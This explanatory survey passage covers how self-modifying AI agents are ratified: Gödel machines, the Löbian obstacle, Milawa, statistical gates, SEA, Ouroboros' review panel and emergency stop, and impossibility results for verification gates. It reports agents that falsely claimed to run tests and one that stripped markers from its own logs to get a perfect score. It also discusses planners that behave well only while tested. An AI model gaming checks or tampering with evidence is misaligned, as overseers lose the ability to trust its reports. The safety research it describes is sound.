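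AI reviewers can relieve people of some of the work, but they are less independent of one another than human reviewers are. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Of the points that only AI reviewers raised, 81.8 percent were correct, so they usefully added to a human panel. But AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9 percent of the time, compared with 3.4 percent for human reviewers. A panel of three AI reviewers found 83 percent of the parts that a human panel criticised, but made only about 46 percent of the same specific criticisms. If the warehouse company replaced its manager with three AI reviewers, a flaw that one missed would be more likely to get past the other two.

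## Proof checkers and tests as ratifiers

At the software company that He and colleagues studied, people stopped examining every change because there were too many. A proof checker or a test can examine them all, but its designers have to state exactly what a change must achieve and decide which parts of the system the agent may never alter.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with two parts. One deals with the environment and can be any ordinary learning method. The other searches for proofs in a formal theory T, whose axioms describe the hardware, the program's initial code, what the designers know about the environment, and a utility function. Utility is typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life, and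 it takes into account the cost of computation, including the search for proofs. A rewrite happens in four steps:

1. The searcher runs small programs that write proofs. They can extend a proof only in a few permitted ways, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference, so no invalid step can enter.
2. One of these programs also writes a candidate, called *switchprog*, that would carry out the rewrite.
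3. A routine called *check* tests whether the last line of the proof is a *target theorem*, which has the form *u(switch at time t) > u(don't switch at time t)*, where u is expected utility.
4. If it is, and there is still time, the machine waits until t and hands control to *switchprog*, which may replace everything, including the searcher and *check*.

If the machine doesn't switch, it keeps its present code and goes on looking for other rewrites. The target theorem therefore compares the candidate with everything the machine might otherwise find later. Schmidhuber concludes that if T is consistent, each rewrite is globally optimal, meaning that the machine does better to start it than to wait for an alternative. Consistency isn't quite enough, because a consistent theory can prove something false. Herreshoff's T-0, for example, is consistent but proves that somebody will press a button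 that nobody ever presses. Schmidhuber's conclusion requires the target theorems proved in T to be true.

The search is also extremely slow at first. Each proof-writing program gets a share of the time that shrinks exponentially with its length. If there are ten possible instructions, a program of twenty instructions gets one part in 10²⁰ of the time. Schmidhuber calls the search optimal in a limited sense, because this slowdown factor stays the same however hard the problem is, and he expects the machine to replace the search with something faster.

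### Whether the Gödel machine meets the Löbian obstacle

The Gödel machine has no outside ratifier. It finds the proofs itself and can rewrite the routine that checks them, so it is in much the same position as A1. It faces the Löbian obstacle when the value of a rewrite depends on proofs it hasn't found yet.

In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine rewrites a subroutine in its proof searcher to run twice as fast, and he suggests that it might easily prove this worthwhile. But a faster searcher only finds target theorems sooner, which helps if they are true. If T proved false ones, the faster searcher would ruin the machine sooner. To rule this out in general, T would have to prove that it never proves a false target theorem. An inconsistent theory proves every target theorem, including the false ones, so T would in effect be proving its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness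 theorem, a consistent T can't do this. If the machine has a known, finite lifetime, T needs to rule out only those proofs of false target theorems that are short enough for the machine to find in time. T may be able to prove that weaker claim, though doing so may take a lot of computation.

Other rewrites avoid the difficulty. Schmidhuber imagines an environment in which the machine gets the most reward by pressing a lever repeatedly. The machine could prove that it should delete its proof searcher and press the lever. Its successor would never act on a proof, so the machine wouldn't have to show in T that later proofs can be trusted.

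Schmidhuber says the safeguard against destructive later changes is that the first change must be provably good with all the later ones taken into account. This demanding standard brings in the obstacle, because the later changes will rest on proofs in T. He relates the machine's limits to Gödel's theorem, but they don't worry him, since where no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, "humans cannot do much either". The warehouse manager is a counterexample, since she believes PA is sound and can therefore approve planners that PA can't prove safe.

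### Milawa and relative claims

The designers of Milawa avoided the obstacle by requiring less. Milawa is a theorem prover, a program that helps people build and check proofs. As Davis and Myreen describe in *The Reflective Milawa Theorem Prover Is Sound* (2015), it starts with a small proof checker that accepts only very simple steps, and it can replace this checker with a more powerful one:

1. The user defines a new checker as a function in Milawa's logic. It might simplify a whole formula in one step where the old checker needs thousands.
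2. The user submits a proof, in a form the current checker accepts, that whatever the new checker accepts is already provable by the original rules.
3. If the current checker accepts this proof, Milawa switches to the new checker, which can later approve another in the same way.

Let □P mean that the original rules prove P, and □′P that the new checker accepts a proof of P. The soundness schema and Milawa's requirement look alike:

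- Soundness schema: □P → P
- Milawa's requirement: □′P → □P

The schema goes from provability to truth, the step that Löb's theorem blocks. Milawa's requirement relates one kind of proof to another and doesn't involve whether P is true. The user can prove the requirement by showing how to expand each large step into small ones.

Under Milawa's rule, the PA ratifier in the warehouse could have accepted the replacement that searched for proofs more effectively, because the ratifier could prove that PA proves the safety of every planner the replacement would accept. This applies the idea behind the split criterion to the checker alone. The designers accept a proof of provability for a change to the checker because they already trust the theory. That trust has to come from outside Milawa. Davis and Myreen proved the original checker sound in HOL4, a different theorem prover with a stronger logic,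 and extended the proof down to the machine code that runs the checker.

Milawa's rule excludes any checker that proves something new. A checker for PA+1 can't replace one for PA, because PA+1 proves that PA is consistent. The rule also prevents some corrections. Suppose the warehouse checker has an axiom that the sensors detect everyone in an aisle, and this turns out to be false. A new checker could drop the axiom, since it would then accept fewer proofs. But it couldn't add a corrected axiom unless that already followed from the old ones. It also couldn't accept statistical evidence in place of a proof. The rule covers only changes to the checker, so an agent would still need another standard for changes to its planner.

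### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu, Lu and colleagues dropped proofs altogether in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). Their system consists of coding agents, each made up of a language model and the program around it, called a *harness*, which gives the model its instructions and tools. The agents can rewrite the harness, but the language model stays the same. The process begins with a single agent in an archive and repeats four steps:

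1. A fixed program picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have produced few offspring.
2. The parent looks at records of failed tasks and edits a copy of its own code to correct a weakness.
3. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks.
4. If it still works and can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score.

An agent can join the archive even if it scores worse than its parent, since a poor agent may have good descendants. A false acceptance does little harm, because a new agent doesn't overwrite an old one. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of a set of tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix real faults in open-source software, up from 20 percent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark with exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent.

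Zhang and colleagues also caught an agent gaming a check. Some agents had claimed to run software tests that they never ran. To discourage this, the researchers scored agents with a function that looked for special markers in the records of each agent's tool use. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The function then detected no false claims, but the agent hadn't solved the problem. Although the agent couldn't edit the scoring function, its code produced the records that the function read. An outside check is therefore not enough if the agent controls the evidence being checked.

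### A budget for false acceptances

Test scores depend partly on chance even when an agent doesn't game the tests, so a gate that accepts every higher score will sometimes accept changes that are not improvements. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, measured how often this happens with agents that revise their own harnesses, using two language models and three sets of reading and programming tasks. On average, 45.59 percent of the changes that such a gate accepted did not improve performance on held-out tasks.

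Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace Schmidhuber's proof with a statistical test. They limit the probability that the gate will ever accept a change that isn't an improvement. Their procedure, as they set it out in a 2026 revision, has five steps:

1. The agent proposes changes and may screen them cheaply on development data.
2. It picks a candidate, and from then on the candidate, the current version, the scoring rule and the test all stay fixed.
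3. The gate sets aside an error allowance for this test before it reveals any results.
4. Both versions attempt the same fresh tasks, and the gate accepts the candidate only if the evidence is strong enough for that allowance.
5. The gate counts the allowance as spent even if the candidate fails, and the agent continues from whichever version is now in use.

One kind of test works like a series of bets. The gate could start with an imaginary dollar and compare the two warehouse planners on one recorded day after another, each day staking half its money on the new planner. If only the new planner gets every order onto the truck, the money grows by half. If only the old planner does, the money falls by half. Otherwise it stays the same. If the new planner is no better than the old one, the bets don't favour the gate, and its chance of ever reaching $40 is at most 1 in 40, so a gate that accepts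 at $40 has at most a 2.5 percent chance of a false acceptance. Ten wins without a loss would be enough, since 1.5¹⁰ is about 58. The guarantee holds even if the gate checks its total every day and stops as soon as it reaches $40, which would invalidate an ordinary test. Statisticians call such tests *anytime-valid*.

The error allowances have to shrink so that their sum stays within a fixed budget. If the budget is δ, the kth test can have an allowance of

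*α_k = δ / (k(k + 1)).*

With a budget of 5 percent, the first test gets 2.5 percent, the second 0.83 percent and the third 0.42 percent, and the total never exceeds 5 percent. The probability of at least one false acceptance is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, so it never exceeds 5 percent either. The tests don't have to be independent, but each must be valid given everything that happened before it.

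This partly answers Yudkowsky's argument for proofs, that the small risks of testing accumulate over repeated changes. A shrinking allowance keeps the total risk bounded however many changes are made, but each change needs stronger evidence than the last. The hundredth test would require $202,000, or 31 wins in a row. This affects small improvements most. Wu and colleagues calculated that one version of their test would accept a modest improvement about 29 percent of the time with a 5 percent allowance, but less than 5 percent of the time with the allowance for the tenth test.

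The budget also limits how likely a false acceptance is, but not how much damage it does. Wu and colleagues define improvement as a higher average score on a stated set of tasks. A new planner could load the trucks faster on nearly every day and still, very rarely, send a robot into an aisle with a person in it. Yudkowsky's argument was about catastrophic changes, which a test of average performance does little to rule out.

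### How well the budget works in practice

The evidence for these gates is mixed. Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs of 40 proposals each, on a problem small enough to calculate the true value of every change. A gate that relied on quick screening made at least one false acceptance in 76.5 percent of runs. The budgeted gate made none and had a slightly higher final score (77.66 percent against 75.82), but it needed about nine times as many evaluations. A simpler gate that allowed a 5 percent chance of false acceptance on every test also made none, with fewer evaluations than the budgeted gate and a marginally better score.

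They then tried the procedure on a program that learns to classify photographs. The first change raised its accuracy by about 12 percentage points, and the gate accepted it. The second scored 0.43 points higher on the development data. In 25,000 fresh comparisons, though, it was right 401 times when the current version was wrong, and wrong 405 times when the current version was right, so the gate refused it. The guarantee covers the trained program, not the procedure that trained it. To approve a new way of training, the gate would have to compare the results of many separate training runs. Wu and colleagues now describe the longer learning experiments from 2025 as exploratory, because the recorded evidence doesn't support some of the reported acceptances.

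Gao and colleagues tested each gate on 900 proposals. One version of the Statistical Gödel Machine accepted none of them, and another accepted three. Their own rival gate limits the expected share of accepted changes that cause more than a tolerated loss, instead of the chance that any bad change gets through. Only 2.78 percent of the changes it accepted were no improvement, and the agents gained an average of 24.84 percentage points. But a gate that accepted every proposal that scored higher did nearly as well, with an average gain of about 23.6 points, because good changes made up for the bad ones. A false acceptance on these tasks loses a few points that a later change can recover, but later improvements wouldn't make up for a change that injures someone.

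### Certificates around a frozen model

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) extends the Statistical Gödel Machine to a larger architecture called SEA, which has four layers. The first is a language model that never changes. The second is a small adapter on top of the model that chooses among short instructions such as "localize and edit early". The third is the harness, which contains the prompts, tools, memory and limits on how many steps the agent may take. The fourth holds the gates and the error budget, and takes no part in the agent's work on its tasks.

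To change the harness, the language model proposes an edit, and the old and new versions attempt the same tasks with the same random settings. The gate calculates a cautious lower estimate of the improvement. It then subtracts a correction, because an edited agent behaves differently and so changes the data on which the gate judges it. If the result is above a small tolerated loss, the edit goes in. Otherwise the gate reports "no solution found" and keeps the old harness. Each decision produces a certificate, a record of the verdict and how much of the error budget it used. The kth edit to reach the formal test gets an allowance of

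*δ_k = δ₀ / (Z × k × (log(k + 1))²),*

where δ₀ is the whole budget and Z is about 3.39. The first edit gets about 61 percent of the budget, the second 12 percent and the tenth half a percent. Z has to have this value for the allowances to add up to exactly δ₀. Sengupta notes that a more obvious choice, with 2 in place of Z, would spend about 169 percent of the budget and silently invalidate the guarantee.

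Sengupta admits that such gates can only select among behaviours that the frozen model already produces. If the model makes the same mistake every time, a gate has no better option to select. SEA therefore includes other mechanisms that search for solutions and test them, but these can't give the model abilities it lacks either. Ten of the 52 tasks sampled from SWE-bench went unsolved by every version of the system that used the strongest model. Freezing the model makes ratification easier, because an edit can't introduce a cleverer reasoner. It also means that SEA avoids the case that makes self-trust difficult, in which an agent must approve a successor that reasons better than it does.

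The experiments barely test the gate for changes to the harness. Sengupta switched it off in the main runs because one round took about 90 minutes, compared with about 7 for the rest of the system. With the strongest model, the full system solved 34 tasks, and a control version with its algorithms turned off solved 29. When the gate ran alone, the agent solved 36, but the gate hadn't accepted a single edit, so this was effectively the control version. Since the same configuration scored 29 on one run and 36 on another, the full system's gain of five tasks could easily be chance. Sengupta also hasn't proved that the combined system keeps the guarantees of its parts, because the agent produces the data and the proposals that the gate has to judge.

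### Ouroboros and review by other models

A panel of language models can judge changes for which nobody has a proof or a suitable test. Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues (2026), in *Ouroboros*, describe a coding agent that uses such a panel to review changes to its own tools, prompts and core program. The agent can schedule its own improvement as a task, or start a repair after noticing a fault in ordinary work. Each change then goes through a fixed sequence:

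1. Automatic checks look for basic problems.
2. The system takes a digital fingerprint of the exact change.
3. Several models review the change against a written constitution. The change can't pass cleanly if too few of them give a verdict.
4. In one setting, another reviewer examines the whole program to see how the change fits in. In a cheaper setting, the system skips this step.
5. The system checks the fingerprint again, so that nobody can alter the change during review, and then adopts it.

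The constitution is a list of principles, and the agent can't delete or demote the first five. They cover the agent's independence, the continuity of its memory, fixing whole classes of error, review of changes to itself, and its freedom to rewrite its own code. Under the first, the agent may not use its independence to get around review, and the operator keeps the authority to shut it down, restore an earlier version or replace it.

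Some controls don't depend on the agent following these principles. A separate supervising program starts the agent and handles the operator's emergency stop before the agent sees the command. The spending limit is also outside the agent, which can't raise it with its ordinary tools. The owner chooses how much the agent may edit: nothing in its own program, everything except the files that govern it, or those files too, subject to review. In the most permissive mode, the agent can propose changes to the rules of its own review. It can also propose switching to a different language model, which Razzhigaev and colleagues treat as a safety risk because the new model might be more capable or less restrained.

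One copy, named Hope, ran for 161 days up to August 2026 and adopted 1,085 changes to itself, most of which it had written. Reviewers recently blocked 63.5 percent of its attempts, but that rate doesn't show how many good changes they blocked or how many bad ones they let through. Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewing models may share the agent's blind spots. They report no case of the agent resisting a shutdown.

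Ouroboros completed 86.74 percent of trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of difficult command-line tasks, ahead of the best earlier result of 83.8 percent. That score excludes one success that the researchers found had relied on a shortcut past a weak test. On OSWorld-Verified, which tests ordinary computer use, Ouroboros scored 90.69 percent against an earlier best of 90.19. But the leading systems in the Terminal-Bench comparison used different language models. On two other benchmarks, where Ouroboros and its rival used the same model, it scored about one point lower on one and less than a point lower on the other. It beat rivals with the same model on a benchmark of learning from experience. The researchers froze the agent for all these tests, so the scores don't measure how much of its ability came from changes it had made to itself.

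### What each design keeps out of reach

| Design | What stays fixed | What a change must pass | Who could change the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | The hardware's basic operation | Proof of higher expected utility | The machine, if it proves that this is useful |
| Milawa | The original logic | Proof that the new checker accepts nothing new | The user, within the original logic |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Language model, tasks, selection program | A working agent; its score affects its chance of offspring | The researchers, though one agent altered the evidence |
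| Statistical Gödel Machine | Evaluator, access to test data, error budget | Statistical evidence of a higher average score | People, with a new argument that the test is valid |
| SEA | Language model, gates, error budget | The same, with a correction for changed behaviour | People |
| Ouroboros | Supervisor, spending limit, emergency stop, core principles | Automatic checks and a panel of models | The owner, or the agent in the most permissive mode |

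Milawa has the clearest answer to who checks a new checker, but only because its logic never grows. The Statistical Gödel Machine and SEA leave that question to people. In Ouroboros, the current reviewers would judge a change to the review rules, and nobody has proved that they would notice a harmful change.

None of these designs fully covers an agent that writes a separate program. The Gödel machine needs a proof only when it rewrites its own code. The part that deals with the environment can act without one, so it could build a second machine that no target theorem covers. Ouroboros can create helper agents, but they can't change the main program directly, because the parent has to check their work and submit it for review. This review protects only the agent's own program. If a user asked Ouroboros to write a warehouse planner and run it on another machine, the planner could go into use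 without the panel reviewing it.

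## The trade-off between flexibility and verifiability

One commenter on *Another take on agent foundations*, a forum post about AI systems that must reason correctly without trial and error, was pessimistic about any protocol for self-modification that researchers install, arguing that it would either let bad changes through or be so strict that self-modification never happens. The commenter expected safe self-modification to come from an AI that understands how its own parts fit together and tests each change on a copy of itself first.

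*Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) reports both failures in one small experiment. A neural network with 240 adjustable numbers steered a simulated robot around three obstacles. Each proposed change altered the numbers at random, and only about 19 percent of the changes to a safe network left it safe. A gate trained once, on 200 labelled examples, accepted 42 percent of the safe changes but also 37 percent of the unsafe ones. Another gate, retrained as results came in, rejected every proposal after the 42nd.

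### Moving the threshold

Many gates score each change on the evidence about it and accept the change if its score is above a threshold. If some bad changes score higher than some good ones, no threshold will accept every good change and reject every bad one. Raising the threshold then lets fewer bad changes through but also rejects more good ones.

Suppose the scores of bad planners follow a bell curve, and the scores of good planners follow the same curve shifted up by one standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. The best possible threshold rule then has these error rates:

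| Bad planners accepted | Good planners refused |
|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 98% |
| 0.0001% | 99.99% |

Because a bell curve has no upper end, this gate can rule out false acceptances completely only by refusing everything.

Better evidence lowers both error rates. If the gate averages 16 independent measurements of each planner, chance variation shrinks to a quarter of its size, so the curves lie four standard deviations apart. A gate that accepts 1 percent of bad planners then refuses about 5 percent of good ones. The trade-off in the table therefore holds for a fixed amount of evidence.

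### A candidate that depends on the verdict

*The Self-Improvement Problem* proves that no automatic gate that always finishes can avoid both errors for every candidate, even if it can read the candidate's whole program. The proof uses a very simple score, which is 1 if a program stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and 0 otherwise. A change is an improvement if it raises the score.

1. Let p be the current agent, a program that outputs 0 and so scores 0.
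2. Suppose a gate V always reaches a verdict and never makes either error.
3. Build a candidate q that contains a copy of V and uses it to find out whether V would accept q as a replacement for p.
4. If V accepts q, q outputs 0. If V refuses q, q outputs 1.
5. If V accepts, q is no better than p, and V has made a false acceptance. If V refuses, q is better than p, and V has made a false rejection.

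The candidate needs access to its own code, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such programs exist, much as the diagonal lemma supplies sentences that refer to themselves. The argument works for any score that depends only on what a program does, as long as some program scores higher than another. In the warehouse, q could be a planner that leaves every order behind if the gate accepts it and plans well if the gate rejects it. Löb's theorem limits reasoners that rely on proofs, but this result also covers test suites, reward models and automated reviewers.

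The paper also proves that a gate cannot always succeed even if it only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals and can read the program that generates the list. The generator can put a candidate like q at the top, which is bad if the gate picks it and good otherwise, and fill the rest of the list with copies of p. Picking either the top candidate or a copy of p is then a false acceptance, and picking nothing misses an improvement.

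Letting the gate toss coins does not help either. Suppose a randomized gate gives the right verdict on every candidate with a probability of at least two thirds, and always finishes, however the coins land. It can then use only finitely many sequences of tosses on any one candidate, so an ordinary program could run the gate on all of them and return the more probable verdict. That program would be right about every candidate, which the theorem rules out.

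Hiding the gate's code keeps the proposer from building q, but q still exists. This protection may eventually fail, because a proposer that sees enough verdicts can learn to predict them.

### Whether such candidates matter

An obvious objection is that nobody would submit a planner that works only when refused. The underlying limit also dates back to Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of what programs do, such as ever outputting 7. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property. *The Self-Improvement Problem* acknowledges that its theorem about gates is close to a restatement of Rice's, and that neither result rules out useful gates in restricted settings.

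As with Nayebi's undecidability result, designers can respond by limiting themselves to programs they can check. Many programming languages have a type checker, which looks for certain mistakes before a program runs. It rejects some harmless programs because it can't confirm that they are harmless, and programmers rewrite them in a form it accepts. The warehouse designers could similarly accept only planners that test every route against the clause about people before using it. This would exclude q without anyone having to work out what q does.

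The reply seems right about q, but the restricted gate would reject a large neural network, which might plan better than any program that people can follow. The most valuable candidates may well be among those that are hard to understand.

One half of q's behaviour is also less contrived than the other, because there is no reason for a real planner to work well only when refused, but it might work well during testing and badly once in use. It could do that without a copy of the gate if it had some sign that the tests were over, such as a live connection to the truck company.

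If their axioms are true, proof gates never accept a change that isn't an improvement, but they miss infinitely many improvements. To show that a new program beats an existing program p, a proof may have to establish that p never produces the right output, perhaps because p runs forever. Some programs run forever even though no proof in the gate's theory shows it. A program could list every proof, and therefore every change the gate would accept, but no program can list all the real improvements, so a gate with true axioms must miss some.

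The theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a human, because they concern procedures that a computer can carry out alone. That leaves open whether a person would judge the difficult cases correctly.

### Checking everything within a limit

A gate can avoid both errors if it judges only what candidates do within a fixed time. Suppose it considers at most 100 proposals. It runs the current agent for a million steps, then runs each proposal for at most a million, and returns the first proposal that scores higher than the current agent. If none does, it reports that there is no improvement. If an improvement means a higher score within a million steps, the gate never accepts a non-improvement and never misses an improvement among the proposals it considers. A candidate like q can no longer make the gate err by running a copy of it, because the copy takes more than a million steps. q runs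 out of time before it can output anything, so it scores 0.

Exhaustive checking requires far more computation once an agent interacts with its surroundings. If the agent could receive any of ten observations at each of 20 steps, the gate would have to check up to 10²⁰ histories. It would also need the exact probability of every observation, which can't be known in a warehouse.

A perfect verdict on the limited score can still mislead. *The Self-Improvement Problem* describes a series of agents that get worse with every accepted change. With ten tasks, the series would run as follows:

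| Agent | Tasks solved in time | Tasks solved too late | Tasks failed | Score within the limit | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| After one change | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| After three changes | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| After five changes | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each change makes one task faster and ruins another that the gate already counted as a failure. No candidate tries to deceive the gate. The paper suggests keeping the short limit for ordinary rounds and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer one, which would reveal the loss. But an agent that learned when the longer evaluations took place could adapt to them.

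### How risks add up

Another commenter on *Another take on agent foundations* worried about an AI that revises its plans millions or billions of times, unless the process that evaluates each revision is extraordinarily robust. If each change has an independent one in a thousand risk of being unsound, the chance that every change is sound is about 37 percent after 1,000 changes and less than 1 percent after 5,000. With any constant risk above zero, that chance approaches zero as the number of changes grows.

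Shrinking allowances, like those of the Statistical Gödel Machine, avoid this. If the nth change has a risk of 0.01/n², the risks are 1 percent, 0.25 percent, 0.11 percent and so on, and their sum is

*0.01 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = 0.01 × π²/6 ≈ 0.0164.*

The total risk therefore stays below 1.7 percent.

Under this schedule, by the thousandth change the ratifier may accept a bad planner with a probability of at most one in a hundred million. Suppose a planner counts as bad if it would send a robot into an occupied aisle on at least one day in a thousand, and the ratifier tests each planner on simulated days. A bad planner gets through N independent days without an accident with a probability of at most 0.999ᴺ, so the ratifier must require:

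| Change | Permitted risk | Simulated days without an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 in 100 | 4,600 |
| 10th | 1 in 10,000 | 9,200 |
| 100th | 1 in a million | 13,800 |
| 1,000th | 1 in 100 million | 18,400 |

The thousandth planner needs only four times as much testing as the first, but these figures assume a perfect simulator. If there is even a one-in-a-thousand chance that the simulator leaves out something important, such as people who crouch, extra simulated days can't bring the real risk down to one in a hundred million.

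The demands are much heavier for a ratifier that learns from labelled examples to recognise bad changes without testing each one. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, also by Scrivens, estimates that the number of examples it needs for the nth change under this schedule grows as n⁴. The tenth change would require 10,000 times as many examples as the first, and the supply would soon run out. But the estimate comes from a formula for how many examples are enough, so it doesn't prove that fewer would fail.

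### A million proposals

The same paper sets two conditions for safe self-improvement over an endless series of proposals. Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts the nth proposal if it is unsafe, and aₙ the probability if it is safe.

- Bounded risk: the sum of all the δₙ is finite.
- Unlimited improvement: the sum of all the aₙ is infinite, so the gate never in effect stops accepting good changes.

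The paper proves that a gate classifying changes by their features can't meet both conditions if the features of safe and unsafe changes overlap by a fixed amount and the risks shrink like 1/n² or any similar power. For the bell curves one standard deviation apart, a gate with risks of 0.01/n² would accept an average of about 0.25 changes in total, even if it ran forever and every proposal were good.

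The proof does not cover risks that shrink more slowly but still have a finite sum, such as 1/(n × (log n)²). SEA, the architecture with certificates around a frozen model, allocates its error budget at almost exactly this rate. At such a rate, a classifier could in principle meet both conditions, but the number of good changes it accepts would grow very slowly.

For a fixed number of proposals, the paper calculates the most that any classifier can achieve, which requires spreading the permitted risk evenly across them. With a million proposals, a total risk of 1 and bell curves one standard deviation apart, the gate may have a one-in-a-million chance of accepting each bad proposal. Its chance of accepting a good one is then about 0.000087, so even if all million proposals were good, it would accept about 87. The paper compares this with about 500,000 for a verifier that never accepts an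 unsafe change. A total risk of 1 is already lenient, because if every proposal were bad, the gate would have a 63 percent chance of accepting at least one.

The figure of 87 depends heavily on how well the gate can tell good changes from bad:

| Distance between the curves | Good proposals accepted out of a million |
|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 87 |
| 2 | about 2,900 |
| 3 | about 40,000 |
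| 5 | about 597,000 |

A gate could move from the first row to the last by averaging 25 independent measurements of each proposal, and would then accept more good changes than the verifier. Scrivens's experiments found distances below 0.1 for three simulated robots, which suggests the opposite, but those changes were random adjustments to a neural network. A planner that an agent has designed and tested should be easier to judge.

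The figure of 500,000 amounts to assuming that the verifier accepts half of all proposals. The verifier starts from one version that is known to be safe on a fixed list of situations. Suppose no robot in those situations comes within 50 centimetres of a person, and changing the planner's settings by one unit moves a robot's path by at most 10 metres. Any change of less than 0.05 units then moves the path by less than 50 centimetres, so it is safe in every situation on the list. The verifier accepts every version less than 0.05 units from the original and rejects all others. Checking the distance takes almost no time.

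In Scrivens's main experiment, this verifier accepted all 500 proposals because they were small, about 30 times smaller than the ones the classifiers had to judge. A typical change of the larger size would have been about 21 times the permitted distance, so the verifier would have refused nearly all of them. When Scrivens searched for the best version within the permitted distance, performance rose by only about 3 percent. For a language model with seven billion parameters, the distance mathematically guaranteed to be safe allows about two steps of ordinary fine-tuning.

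To go further, the verifier has to establish that a new version is safe and start again from there. Scrivens did this ten consecutive times with a simulated robot arm. The arm improved steadily, and there were no false acceptances. But each restart requires the full, demanding safety check that the quick distance check was meant to avoid. Two conventional methods also made no false acceptances when Scrivens gave them full access to that check.

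The two kinds of gate also use different information. The theorem assumes that the classifier receives a short summary of each change, in which safe and unsafe changes look alike, while the verifier has access to every parameter. A rule that accepts every change within a certain distance of the current system is also a classifier. The theorem doesn't rule it out because that region contains no unsafe changes. The comparison is good evidence for looking for such regions, but a rewritten planning program is seldom close to the old one, so the method suits fine adjustments better than new designs.

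### Limiting what an agent can become

Restricting how an agent can change itself can also help it learn. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) describes a *utility-learning tension*, in which a change that looks better on the available evidence weakens the agent's ability to learn from evidence.

Suppose the warehouse agent uses records from 30 days to predict which aisles people will use. It may add factors to its prediction rule, such as the weather or the day's first order. Each addition lets the rule fit the 30 days a little better, so each looks like an improvement. With enough factors, the rule could fit any 30 days perfectly, even if people had moved at random, so a perfect fit would be no evidence that it can predict the 31st day.

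A standard measure of this flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a set of rules can label in every possible way. Wang and colleagues prove that an agent keeps a general guarantee of learning from enough data if and only if all the rules it could ever reach, taken together, have a finite VC dimension. Limiting each version of the agent separately isn't enough, because versions that each allow only a few rules could together allow every possible rule.

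They propose a gate with two requirements. The new version must make fewer errors on separate data by more than a set margin, and it must belong to a family of rules that the designers fixed in advance and whose VC dimension is below a cap. With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error rate by at least some amount τ. It follows that the number of accepted changes is at most

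*(initial error − lowest possible error) / τ.*

If the agent starts with a 30 percent error rate, can't get below 10 percent, and must improve by at least 2 percentage points with each accepted change, the gate can accept at most ten.

This bound casts doubt on the condition of unlimited improvement. If performance has a ceiling, a gate that requires a minimum real gain must eventually stop accepting changes, which is not a failure. Yet a gate that accepted harmless but useless changes forever would meet the condition. The number of accepted changes is therefore a poor measure of the downside of strictness, and the improvement lost would be a better one.

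The guarantee assumes that the data always come from the same source, so it would not hold if people changed their routes because the robots had changed theirs. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that large neural networks often learn well even though their capacity is far too great for guarantees of this kind. An agent that exceeds the cap may still learn, but nobody can guarantee it in advance.

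*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies this trade-off to human oversight, where people's corrections are also a limited set of examples. If the manager objects to three of the agent's plans, an agent with unlimited capacity could change exactly those three and learn nothing about similar ones. On this view, capping capacity reduces flexibility somewhat but keeps corrections effective. The argument rests on worst-case guarantees, so it shows that corrections might stop working, but not how likely this is.

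### When a bad change can be undone

How strict a gate should be depends on what its errors cost. Suppose a good change gains g, a bad one loses l, and the chance that the change is bad is p. Accepting is worthwhile on average if

*p < g / (g + l).*

Designers can use a much less strict gate when changes can be reversed. If a bad planner costs five times as much as a good one gains, because the company has to reload some trucks and restore the old version, the gate can approve a planner with up to a one in six chance of being bad. If a bad planner could cost 10,000 times as much as a good one gains, that chance must be below about one in 10,000.

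One commenter, who thought protocols were either too lax or too strict, argued that most faults make a system somewhat worse without drastically changing its behaviour, so an AI can usually evaluate a change after making it and undo it if necessary. For example, OpenAI Five played the video game Dota 2 well despite a bug that penalised its players for reaching level 25.

Another commenter asked whether this also applies to changes in how a system evaluates its changes, citing Eurisko, an early AI program that could modify its own rules of thumb. Eurisko sometimes damaged itself badly enough to stop working, and its programmer had to notice and restart it. The first commenter suggested testing each change on a copy, using problems where the change should help or do harm. That protects the system only if the old version evaluates the results, since a copy with damaged criteria for improvement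 might approve its own changes.

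## Long chains of successors and changes to the ratifier

If each version of an agent evaluates the next, the ninety-ninth version approves the hundredth, which neither the first agent nor its designers ever examined. Whether the hundredth still serves the original goal depends on how errors carry over from one version to the next. Two papers use almost the same mathematical model but reach very different conclusions, because one assumes that the agent always makes the best choice and the other allows slightly worse choices.

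### Perfectly rational agents

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that acts in steps. As in Fallenstein and Soares's model, each action both affects the world and determines what runs next, in this case by naming the policy that will choose the next action. The agent can switch to any policy that has a name at any step, which deliberately exaggerates what real agents can do.

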